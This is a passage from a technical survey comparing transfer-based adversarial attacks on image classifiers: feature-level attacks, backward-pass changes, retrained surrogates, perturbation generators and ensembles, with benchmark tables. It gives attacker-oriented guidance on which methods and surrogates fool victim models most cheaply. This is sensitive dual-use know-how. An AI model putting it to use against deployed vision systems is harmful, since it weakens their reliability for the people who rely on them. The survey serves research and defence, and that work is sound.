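ILA++ replaces v with a direction it learns from the first attack. It records the features and loss at each step, then fits a linear model that predicts the loss from the change in features.

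**FIA** (feature importance-aware attack) tries to damage only the features that matter for the correct label. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the original image, each with random pixels missing.
2. For each copy x̃_n, compute how the surrogate's score s for the correct label changes as each feature increases.
3. Average these gradients to get an importance weight w_j for each feature j.
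4. Change the image to minimise the weighted sum of its features.

$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s(\tilde{x}_n)}{\partial f_j}, \qquad \min_{x'} \sum_j w_j\, f_j(x')$$

Suppose three features have weights of +2, +0.1 and −1 for the label "dog". A plain distance loss counts a change of 5 in any of them equally. Under FIA, lowering the first by 5 counts for 10, lowering the second by 5 counts for 0.5, and raising the third by 5 counts for 5, because that feature is evidence against a dog. Removing pixels when computing the weights is meant to make them depend less on accidental details of the image.

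**NAA** (neuron attribution-based attack) averages gradients along a straight path from a black image b to the original image. It estimates the contribution of feature j as

$$A_j = \big(f_j(x') - f_j(b)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_j}\Big(b + \tfrac{n}{N}(x-b)\Big)$$

and minimises the total. NAA can weight positive and negative contributions differently, but Zhao and colleagues weight them equally. The term f_j(b) is constant, so NAA's loss then has the same form as FIA's. The two attacks differ only in their copies, which are darker in NAA and have missing pixels in FIA.

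Both attacks can compute their weights once, before the first step. With 30 copies and 50 steps, each then needs about 80 gradients per image, compared with 250 for an image transformation that averages gradients over five copies per step.

### FIA and NAA lead their family

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a middle layer works best because the last layer is too specific to the model, while the early ones capture little beyond colour and texture. They therefore used the second of ResNet-50's four main stages for every method except TAP. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16/255, with DI from the previous section for comparison.

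| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| AA | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| TAP | 77.0% | 77.6% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| ILA | 94.5% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| NAA | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |

FIA beats DI by about 19 points on Inception-v3 and 25 on ViT, while computing far fewer gradients. But its mean squared change to the image is about 40% larger, so it uses more of the same perturbation budget. FIA's lead over NAA also depends on the budget, and at 8/255 NAA is slightly ahead on Inception-v3 and ViT.

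Zhao and colleagues attribute AA's poor result to its lack of the usual loss on the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because FIA and NAA don't use that loss either. Unlike AA, though, they use importance weights derived from the score for the correct label, which direct the attack towards features that affect the classification.

### Changing the backward pass

**SGM** (skip gradient method) uses the shortcuts in networks such as ResNet. A block in these networks adds a computed change F to its input, so z_{i+1} = z_i + F(z_i). SGM shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through F:

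$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i+1}}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\right), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.5. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so the part of the gradient that passes through F in all of them shrinks by a factor of 65,536, while the part that takes every shortcut doesn't shrink. The attack needs no extra gradients and doesn't change the surrogate's predictions.

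Other methods change how the gradient passes through ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Its derivative is either 1 or 0, and a zero stops the gradient. **LinBP** (linear backpropagation) treats the derivative as 1 for all inputs in the backward pass from a chosen layer onwards. **BPA** (backward propagation attack) uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and also smooths the gradient through max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

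**IAA** (intrinsic adversarial attack) replaces ReLU with Softplus, another smooth function, and scales the F part of each block. An automatic search chooses the amounts of smoothing and scaling. The table shows how much of the gradient each function lets through for different inputs, using Zhao and colleagues' smoothing setting of 15 for Softplus.

| Function in the backward pass | Input −1 | Input −0.1 | Input +0.1 | Input +1 |
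|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line (LinBP) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus (IAA) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| SiLU (BPA) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

In TransferAttackEval, IAA was the best of the altered surrogates on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, at 99.5% and 99.2%, with LinBP just behind at 98.1% and 97.4%. IAA's lead was larger on ViT, where it reached 50.2% against LinBP's 40.0%. Unlike SGM and LinBP, IAA also changes the surrogate's predictions. The altered network classified only 34.9% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 100% for the original, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be accurate to produce attacks that transfer well.

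Two further methods are for vision transformers, in which attention weights determine how much information each image patch takes from the others. **PNA** (pay no attention) treats these weights as constants in the backward pass, so the gradient ignores how a change to the image would alter them. **SE** (self-ensemble) applies the network's final classifier to the output of every block and attacks all these predictions together, as if they came from a group of shallower and deeper models.

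### Two scores for SGM

TransferAttackEval gives two different success rates for SGM against DenseNet-121. In the main results, SGM succeeds 79.1% of the time, slightly less than PGD at 79.6%, so it offers no benefit. In a separate comparison of the altered surrogates, it succeeds 90.3% of the time, which would be a clear improvement.

Zhao and colleagues changed the forward pass as well as the backward pass for the separate comparison, but this probably does not explain the gap, because they changed LinBP in the same way and its score is 98.1% in both places. The 90.3% figure also appeared in the main results of their 2022 version. The later version has new SGM scores for the three undefended convolutional victims but the same scores for the nine general defences. Zhao and colleagues most likely left the old figure in the separate comparison by mistake.

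The new figure may still be wrong. At half the budget, SGM scores 69.8% on DenseNet-121 and PGD scores 53.9%. Eight other attacks score between 67% and 78% at that budget, and all of them reach at least 85% at the full budget. SGM's 79.1% would be an odd exception to this pattern, while 90.3% would fit it. The other benchmarks also find that SGM clearly improves transfer from ResNet-50, so TransferAttackEval's low score on this one victim is weak evidence against SGM.

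### The same methods on a strong back-end

In its central experiment, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* adds each of these methods first to plain I-FGSM and then to TA-Bench's combination of momentum and four image alterations. The table shows the average victim accuracy (AAA), so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Method added | On plain I-FGSM | On the strong back-end |
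|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

NAA gains almost 19 points on plain I-FGSM but nothing on the strong back-end. With the same change of back-end, FIA goes from a gain of 11.5 points to a loss of 11.7, and the gain from ILA++ falls from 11.7 points to less than one.

Even that point may come from tuning on the same ten models. On the 15 other victims that Li and colleagues tested, ILA++ has an AAA of 52.96%, compared with 52.65% for the back-end alone.

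The original ILA does better at a larger budget. At 16/255, which many of the original papers used, it lowers the back-end's AAA from 22.73% to 17.69%. At 8/255, ILA and the back-end tie at 52.65% on the 15 other victims. ILA helps with seven of the ten surrogates, usually by a few points, but a large loss with the transformer Swin-B cancels these gains. With that surrogate, victim accuracy is 63.99% under ILA and 48.68% under the back-end alone. An attacker who avoids Swin-B could reasonably still use ILA.

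### What survived

The methods that change backpropagation did better, though the result depends heavily on the surrogate. The table shows average victim accuracy with and without each method.

| Method and surrogate | I-FGSM alone | I-FGSM with the method | Strong back-end alone | Strong back-end with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 72.56% | 35.70% | 31.97% |
| SGM, EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% | 79.64% | 52.98% | 27.82% |
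| SGM, Swin-B | 94.81% | 90.55% | 45.24% | 24.27% |
| PNA, DeiT-B | 90.28% | 87.14% | 36.58% | 19.76% |
| SE, DeiT-B | 90.28% | 89.18% | 36.58% | 18.61% |
| SE, ViT-B | 90.28% | 90.15% | 32.74% | 35.93% |
| LinBP, ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 89.05% | 33.64% | 18.81% |
| LinBP, EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% | 96.96% | 52.98% | 90.10% |

SGM has the most consistent record. Li and colleagues repeated the strong back-end test in three ways: on the 15 other victims, at twice the budget, and with a limit on the perturbation's overall size. SGM improved the attack every time from each of the eight surrogates that have the necessary shortcuts. On the 15 other victims, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 16.8 points, depending on the surrogate.

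SE and PNA help mainly when the surrogate is one of some transformers. SE halves victim accuracy when the surrogate is DeiT-B but makes the attack slightly worse when it is ViT-B, although the two networks share an architecture and differ only in training. On the 15 other victims, PNA also helps with DeiT-B and Swin-B as surrogates and harms the attack with ViT-B.

LinBP gives the best result on the 15 other victims when ConvNeXt-B is the surrogate, lowering their accuracy to 30.81%. Averaged over all ten surrogates, however, adding LinBP weakens the strong back-end attack on these victims, with an AAA of 64.06%.

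The table also shows that weak back-ends can hide a good method as well as make a redundant one look useful. On plain I-FGSM, SE barely helps attacks from DeiT-B and LinBP slightly harms attacks from ConvNeXt-B, yet both methods are among the best in TA-Bench when combined with the strong back-end. Plain I-FGSM fools so few victims that differences in percentage points can look small, but SE also multiplies the odds of fooling a victim by only 1.1 on I-FGSM, compared with 2.5 on the strong back-end.

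### What momentum shows about the newer methods

The TransferAttack benchmark tests most of these methods on top of momentum alone, a much weaker back-end than TA-Bench's. The last column below gives each method's mean score on the 12 models other than the surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Method | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 37.7% | 34.5% |
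| FIA | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 42.1% |
| IAA | 48.1% | 43.7% |
| BPA | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| P2FA | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Some of the published averages for feature attacks don't match the individual scores. For example, FIA's 13 scores average 41.0%, but the published average is 38.6%. The lower figure understates FIA's gain over momentum, which is about three points on the models that matter.

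That is still far less than FIA gained in TransferAttackEval. On ViT, Wang and colleagues report 12.6% for FIA and 14.5% for momentum, while Zhao and colleagues report 61.8% and 31.4%. Wang's group ran FIA for ten steps and Zhao's ran it for fifty, so Wang's runs may have stopped too early. A poor choice of layer could also be responsible.

The result for RPA (random patch attack), also in the benchmark, makes a problem with FIA's settings more likely. RPA computes its weights much as FIA does, but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. It averages 57.3% on the 12 models, 21 points more than FIA. That is a large difference for such a small change, though better masks might account for all of it.

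The two best feature attacks also build on FIA's idea. **BFA** (black-box feature-driven attack) computes its weights from images produced during an ordinary attack instead of from masked copies of the original. It is meant to separate features that matter only to the surrogate from those that other models share, and it handles evidence for and against the correct label differently. **P2FA** (pixel-to-feature attack) changes the important features directly several times, then searches for pixels that would produce the changed features.

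BFA scores about the same here as SIA, which averages 68.8% and is the block-based image transformation from the previous section. BPA leads LinBP by 22 points, which suggests that smoothing the backward pass works better than ignoring ReLU altogether, although BPA's treatment of max-pooling may also contribute to the lead.

TA-Bench doesn't include BFA, P2FA or BPA, so their gains over momentum could still overlap with those from image transformations. The size of their gains is only weak evidence against this, because NAA lowered the AAA of plain I-FGSM from 83.71% to 44.67% at 16/255 but added nothing to the strong back-end.

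### Does failure on a strong back-end refute a method?

NAA's failure there is compatible with its original result. NAA transfers much better than I-FGSM, and its weights may well identify features that several models share. The simplest explanation for the failure is that NAA and the image transformations fool largely the same victim models on the same images.

Adding the strong back-end to NAA lowers AAA by 30 points, but adding NAA to the strong back-end doesn't lower it at all. The back-end also computes only one gradient per step. An attacker who had to choose between them would therefore choose the back-end.

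FIA raises the AAA from about 42% to 54%. If it were merely redundant, the AAA would stay near 42%, so FIA must interfere with the back-end. One possible reason is that FIA replaces the usual loss instead of adding to it. Another is that its weights belong to fixed positions in the feature map. If the back-end resizes and shifts the image, a dog's head may move to a position whose weight FIA computed for the background. But NAA has both properties and does much less harm, so neither reason is sufficient.

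The harm also varies greatly with the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Strong back-end alone | With FIA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 38.22% |
| VGG-19 | 48.33% | 52.38% |
| Inception-v3 | 58.62% | 58.38% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 51.21% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 76.93% |
| Swin-B | 45.24% | 62.00% |

FIA adds almost nothing to the attack when the attacker uses one of the three older convolutional networks, and it seriously weakens the attack with the three newer models. The AAA of 54.14% therefore overstates how much FIA hurts an attacker who uses ResNet-50, though that attacker still gains nothing from it.

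The best remaining argument for the methods that failed is that the image transformations stayed at their default strength. A feature loss, like SI, might work better with gentler transformations.

LinBP's bad score with EfficientNetV2-M shows that the tuning of the methods themselves was also limited. LinBP lets the attacker choose the layer from which to ignore the activation function, and choosing a layer close to the output should change the gradient very little. A wide enough search should therefore have found a setting that did little harm. The score is stronger evidence against the settings that Li and colleagues tried than against LinBP in general.

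SGM is protected against such failures because setting γ to 1 recovers the back-end exactly. Carefully tuned SGM should therefore never do much worse than the back-end on the models used for tuning. Its results on the 15 other victims are more convincing evidence, because tuning doesn't guarantee a gain on them.

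## Do retrained surrogates and perturbation generators earn their training cost?

Retraining the surrogate can improve even a strong attack, but the best kind of retraining depends on the attack it is paired with, the perturbation budget and the victim's defences. MoreBayesian and LGV attack many slightly different versions of the surrogate, and in TA-Bench they still help an attack that already uses good image transformations. RFA and DRA work best with a plain attack, a large budget or a defended victim. Generators, networks that output a perturbation in a single pass, lead TransferAttackEval at a budget of 16/255, but most fall behind at 8/255.

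### Four ways to retrain a surrogate

**RFA** uses adversarial training, the standard way of hardening a classifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on each training image. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image nearby:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

A short attack finds a damaging change δ, and the training step then updates the weights on the altered image. Patterns that a small change can reverse stop being useful, so the model comes to rely on more robust ones.

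RFA needs only a little of this. Zhao and colleagues test a light version that limits the L2 norm of δ to 0.1, presumably with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, each would change by less than 0.07/255. Their heavy version allows changes of up to 8/255 at every pixel.

**DRA** fine-tunes an existing classifier so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

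$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)\big\|^2$$

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and p(x|y) is the true density of images in that class. If the two gradients match, a step that lowers the classifier's confidence in "dog" also makes the image less like real pictures of dogs, so it should mislead other classifiers too.

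Nobody knows the true density, but integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant, the penalty equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where tr adds up the second derivatives for the individual pixels. The first term penalises large gradients, so DRA probably makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes, as adversarial training does. That would explain why DRA and RFA behave so similarly in the tests below.

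**LGV** (large geometric vicinity) continues to train an existing model with a learning rate so high that the weights don't settle. The attacker saves models along the way and attacks them one after another in random order.

**MoreBayesian**, or MBA in the TransferAttack benchmark, starts from the fact that many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to each set. One fine-tuning run gives an approximate posterior, from which the attack samples M sets of weights and raises their average loss:

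$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_{\theta_m}(x'),\, y)$$

LGV and MoreBayesian vary the model, much as image transformations vary the input. In TA-Bench, both use one version of the model per step, so the attack needs no extra gradients.

### A reversal on the strong back-end

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* compares the four methods with an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows average victim accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The hardened victims are three modern, adversarially trained networks.

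| Surrogate | Plain I-FGSM | Strong back-end | Strong back-end, 15 other victims | Strong back-end, hardened victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% | 52.38% | 94.17% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 62.08% | 86.37% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 68.80% | 88.32% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 47.13% | 92.97% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 50.79% | 93.25% |

With plain I-FGSM, RFA and DRA each lower victim accuracy by about 40 points, far more than MoreBayesian and LGV do. With the strong back-end, RFA and DRA do worse than a surrogate with no retraining, while MoreBayesian and LGV do better, by 8.6 and 3.9 points. Those gains shrink to 5.3 and 1.6 points on the 15 other victims.

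Adding the image transformations to DRA raises victim accuracy from 48.55% to 51.10%, so overlap with them can't fully explain DRA's result. The transformations may weaken the perturbation too much. The back-end drops half of the perturbation's patches at every step, and a surrogate that resists small changes may give little useful gradient for what remains.

If this explanation is right, a larger budget should reduce the problem. At 16/255 on the strong back-end, victim accuracy is 15.30% with the ordinary surrogate, 14.66% with DRA, 10.93% with LGV and 9.67% with RFA. DRA and RFA no longer harm the attack, and RFA beats LGV. This fits the explanation, but other effects of the larger budget could also produce it.

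The ranking also changes for the hardened victims, where RFA and DRA lead even on the strong back-end. Li and colleagues attribute RFA's lead to its being trained in the same way as the victims. But all the attacks are weak here, since even RFA, the best of them, leaves the victims 86.37% accurate.

Li and colleagues took the models from the inventors' code repositories, so the comparison includes only one published training result per method. Another training run could give a somewhat different surrogate, which matters most for LGV's 1.6-point gain and least for the large swings in RFA's and DRA's results.

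### Why DRA comes first in the TransferAttack benchmark

DRA averages 86.4% in the TransferAttack benchmark, the highest score of any altered convolutional surrogate. Wang and colleagues ran it for ten steps with momentum and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their table lists the seven ordinary victim models separately from the five defences and leaves out ResNet-50. AWT, which scored second highest, adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack.

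| Attack | Seven ordinary victims | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ordinary surrogate | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| LGV | 64.6% | 44.1% |
| AWT | 80.9% | 60.5% |
| MBA (MoreBayesian) | 82.8% | 56.6% |
| DRA | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

DRA beats MBA by 5 points on the ordinary victims and by 26 on the defences, so most of its lead in the average comes from the defences. It also matches OPS on the defences, although OPS normally averages 200 gradients per step and DRA needs one. The benchmark lists LGV and MBA with the attacks that use several surrogates. If those two used the other convolutional networks as surrogates, their scores on ordinary victims are too high for this comparison.

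DRA's first place is consistent with its last place on the strong back-end, because TA-Bench and the TransferAttack benchmark give similar results for DRA when the budget is large and the back-end is simple. In TA-Bench, DRA on plain I-FGSM at 16/255 leaves the victims 13.43% accurate, which is a success rate of 86.6%. In the TransferAttack benchmark, its success rate on ordinary victims is 88.2%, though the victims and numbers of steps differ.

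They also agree on the order of DRA, MoreBayesian and LGV under those conditions. The TransferAttack benchmark does not test DRA with image transformations. In TA-Bench at 16/255, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 with the strong back-end succeed 84.7% of the time, two points less than attacks from DRA without it. Retraining the surrogate and transforming the image are therefore about equally effective against ordinary victims at this budget.

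### How robust should the surrogate be?

In TransferAttackEval, the light and heavy versions of RFA show that more adversarial training isn't always better. The table gives success rates with plain PGD. The hardened victim misclassifies 22.2% of the images without any attack.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | ViT, 16/255 | Hardened victim, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | ViT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
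| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 53.9% | 12.7% |
| Light RFA | 99.1% | 63.1% | 24.8% | 92.9% | 41.6% |
| Heavy RFA | 77.7% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 22.7% | 17.6% |

Lightly training the surrogate greatly improves attacks on ordinary victims but barely helps against the hardened victim. Heavy training has nearly the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues point out that the heavily trained surrogate is a poor source of attacks at 8/255 because it was trained to resist changes of exactly that size.

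Light RFA also has the highest success rate of all 23 attacks on Inception-v3 and ViT at 8/255. It computes one gradient per step, and few methods in TransferAttackEval improve success as much with so little computation during the attack. Its mean squared change to the image at 16/255 is only about 26% larger than PGD's.

Two newer studies examine hardened surrogates on a larger scale. *Defense That Attacks* covers 36 architectures, each trained once normally and once adversarially at 2/255. The transfer test uses both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and both versions of eight larger ones as victims. Its attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients. It computes 20 gradients per step and has a perturbation budget of 16/255.

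Hardened surrogates produced stronger attacks against both ordinary and hardened victims. Ordinary victims were 26.58% accurate on average under attacks from hardened surrogates, compared with 32.88% under attacks from ordinary ones. The gap was much larger for hardened victims, which were 13.16% and 48.09% accurate, respectively.

The hardened victims were only about 59% to 69% accurate before any attack, which accounts for much of the error in the last figure. This doesn't affect the comparison between surrogates, because they were all tested on the same victims and images. A more serious limitation is that the transfer test used a single attack at a single budget, eight times the budget used in training.

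The researchers suggest that hardened models share features that correspond to whole objects. For example, a hardened DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds more to feather texture and background. If so, disrupting the bird's shape should mislead more models than disrupting its texture. This explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

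Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as victims. For each dataset, the surrogates included the least robust, the median and the most robust of the available hardened models. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

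The table shows the victims' average error rate over the nine attacks.

| Victims | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Median hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

An attacker does better with a surrogate of the same kind as the victim. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated the threat to hardened models by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet because they used only ordinary surrogates.

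These factors compare the errors that the best attacks add. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate adds 4.61 points to the hardened victims' error rate, and the best from a median hardened surrogate adds 17.19. Switching to the hardened surrogate raises the total error rate from 16.9% to 29.5%, which is less than double. The ImageNet factor comes from a game-theoretic model in which the defender sometimes deploys an ordinary classifier so that the attacker can't be sure which kind it faces.

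Fenaux and colleagues disagree with *Defense That Attacks* about ordinary victims. They found hardened surrogates far worse there, while the other study found them somewhat better. The size of the attack relative to the training is a likely reason:

| Test | Training budget | Attack budget | Hardened surrogate against ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks* | 2/255 | 16/255 | Better |
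| Heavy RFA, TransferAttackEval | 8/255 | 16/255 | Better on two victims, worse on two |
| Heavy RFA, TransferAttackEval | 8/255 | 8/255 | Much worse on two victims, slightly better on two |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Varies, with robustness measured at 4/255 | 4/255 | Much worse |

An adversarially trained surrogate seems to help against ordinary victim models when the attack's perturbation budget is well above the one used in training. The tests also differ in their attacks and models, so an experiment that varies only the training perturbation budget is needed to test this pattern.

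Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's robustness correlates with how well its attacks transfer to other hardened models. Across ten surrogates of increasing robustness, they found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks. They conclude that robustness isn't a significant factor, but with only ten surrogates, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

In the same study, LGV raised the ordinary victims' error rate to 95.5% when it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, while no other attack got past 33%. Fenaux and colleagues believe that LGV's extra training, which includes no adversarial images, removes the surrogate's robustness. Against hardened victims, LGV produced an error rate of only 16.1% from the same surrogate, compared with 27.8% for Admix, which supports their explanation. Fine-tuning with LGV is therefore a poor choice for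 an attacker who wants to use a model's robustness.

### Generators

The attacker trains a generator as follows:

1. Give the generator a training image, clip the perturbation it produces to the budget, and add it to the image.
2. Pass the result to a fixed classifier, which serves as the surrogate.
3. Compute a loss that rewards misleading the classifier.
4. Update the generator's weights and leave the classifier unchanged.

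After training, the attacker can clip the output to any budget and needs neither gradients nor the surrogate.

The methods differ mainly in the loss. **GAP** uses the ordinary classification loss. **CDA** uses a relative loss, which compares the classifier's class scores for the perturbed and original images. **GAPF** uses a feature loss like those in the previous section. **BIA** also attacks features but first pools them across channels, which discards some detail. **TTP** trains a generator for a particular target class, so that the perturbed images resemble that class in the surrogate's feature space. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues call CDA "CDTP" and GAPF "LTP".

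Zhao and colleagues rank the generators as the strongest family overall. The table shows how much this ranking depends on the budget and includes DI and light RFA for comparison.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 | ViT, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | Inception-v3, 8/255 | ViT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 93.5% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 34.4% | 15.9% |
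| TTP | 97.1% | 89.0% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 42.2% | 21.0% |
| BIA | 97.1% | 88.2% | 50.3% | 72.3% | 41.6% | 18.7% |
| DI | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 91.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Light RFA | 99.1% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 92.9% | 73.1% | 41.6% |

CDA has the highest success rate of any attack on ViT at 16/255, but at 8/255 it does worse than plain momentum on three of the four undefended victims. Of the generators, only GAPF stays near the top on the convolutional networks at the smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues write that their findings still hold at 8/255, but the generator family loses its lead there.

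Zhao and colleagues trained GAP at several perturbation budgets and found that moderate ones, including the 10/255 they chose, worked best for every test budget, so the training budget isn't an obvious cause.

A more likely cause is the kind of perturbation that generators produce, which varies little from one image to the next. Almost every CDA image ends up labeled "harp". At 16/255, a harp-like texture can overwhelm a photograph, but at half that strength the original object may still dominate.

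That texture is also easy to see. At 16/255, the mean squared change is about 2.5 times PGD's for CDA and 1.9 times PGD's for GAPF. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, ten graduate students compared pairs of altered images and judged the generators' images worst in quality.

In the comparison at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues also used different surrogates, training the generators (GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA) against ResNet-152 but running the iterative attacks on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues avoided this mismatch by running their strong back-end on the same ResNet-152. They report victim accuracy at 8/255, averaged below separately over three older convolutional networks, four transformers and all ten victims.

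| Attack | Older convolutional networks | Transformers | All ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF | 9.3% | 81.2% | 52.91% |
| BIA | 26.3% | 91.0% | 68.24% |
| CDA | 41.3% | 86.1% | 69.96% |
| TTP | 45.1% | 94.3% | 77.92% |
| Strong back-end | 6.8% | 45.8% | 31.14% |

GAPF is the best generator, as it was in TransferAttackEval at this budget, but it trails the strong back-end by 22 points. The two are close on older convolutional networks, and most of the gap comes from newer victim models. TransferAttackEval mainly uses older convolutional networks and includes no attack that combines several image transformations, so it was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

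The generators do better in the TransferAttack benchmark, which uses the larger budget. GAPF succeeds 87.5% of the time on the seven ordinary victims in the earlier table, about as often as DRA. But GAPF averages only 52.7% on the five defences, where DRA reaches 82.3%.

The benchmarks report very different results for one of those defences, NRP, a network designed to remove perturbations before classification. CDA succeeds against it 3.9% of the time in TransferAttackEval and 70.8% in the TransferAttack benchmark. Both tests use a perturbation limit of 16/255, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the defence or trained the generator. Neither figure alone reliably shows whether a defender could filter out these perturbations.

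### When the training pays off

None of the benchmarks reports what it cost to train the surrogates or generators, but counting gradients gives a rough idea. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so one pass through them takes about 1.28 million gradient computations. If training takes E passes and saves s gradients per attacked image, the attacker breaks even after

$$n = \frac{1{,}281{,}167\,E}{s}$$

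images. TA-Bench's back-end uses 100 gradients per image, and a generator uses none. A generator must therefore produce about 12,800 images for each pass of training before it saves computation. The true number is higher, because each training step involves both the generator and the classifier. Someone who wants to alter a few hundred photographs would do better to run the back-end, which is also the stronger attack at 8/255.

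Fine-tuning saves compute much sooner when the alternative attack needs many gradients per image. OPS with 200 copies and ten steps uses 2,000 gradients per image, while DRA with momentum uses ten. DRA therefore makes up the compute used in each pass of fine-tuning after attacking about 640 images, and it is as successful as OPS against the five defences. Adversarial training from scratch takes considerably more compute than this fine-tuning because it needs many passes and also has to attack the training images.

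Many attackers can skip this training. Fenaux and colleagues used publicly available hardened models, and Li and colleagues downloaded both the retrained surrogates and the generators they used. Once a research group publishes a trained model, any number of attackers can use it, so defenders shouldn't rely on the training requirement to deter attacks. Attackers still have to do the training themselves if they need something that nobody has published, such as a TTP generator for an unusual target class.

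An attacker can also download a better surrogate instead of retraining one. On TA-Bench's 15 other victims, the strong back-end leaves accuracy at 47.13% with MoreBayesian on ResNet-50, but at 42.13% with an unmodified ViT-B and 42.48% with an unmodified ConvNeXt-B. Eight of these victims are transformers, which probably favours ViT-B. Still, changing the architecture lowered accuracy more here than retraining ResNet-50 did. Retraining might improve ViT-B or ConvNeXt-B too, but Li and colleagues left that to future work.

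## Do newer ways of combining several surrogates beat plain averaging?

Attacking four surrogates at once transfers far better than attacking one, but none of the newer ways of combining them clearly beats plain averaging in the TransferAttack benchmark. The strongest argument for the newer methods is that the benchmark doesn't test ensembles that mix convolutional networks with transformers. TransferBench, which studies attacks that also query the victim model, finds that elaborate methods do worse than simple baselines in that setting.

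### Three kinds of average

An image that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Suppose the attacker has K surrogates. Write p_k for the probability that surrogate k gives to the correct label y, and l_k for its logits, the raw class scores from which it computes its probabilities. The attack can average at three levels:

$$\text{probabilities: } -\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) \qquad \text{logits: } -\log \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k l_k\Big)_y \qquad \text{losses: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_k -\log p_k$$

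The choice affects which surrogate the attack concentrates on. In an invented example with two labels, surrogate A still gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, while surrogate B, already fooled, gives it 0.01. The last two columns show how much weight the attack puts on each surrogate, measured by how much the combined loss rises when that surrogate's logit for the correct label falls slightly.

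| What the attack averages | Combined loss | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|---|
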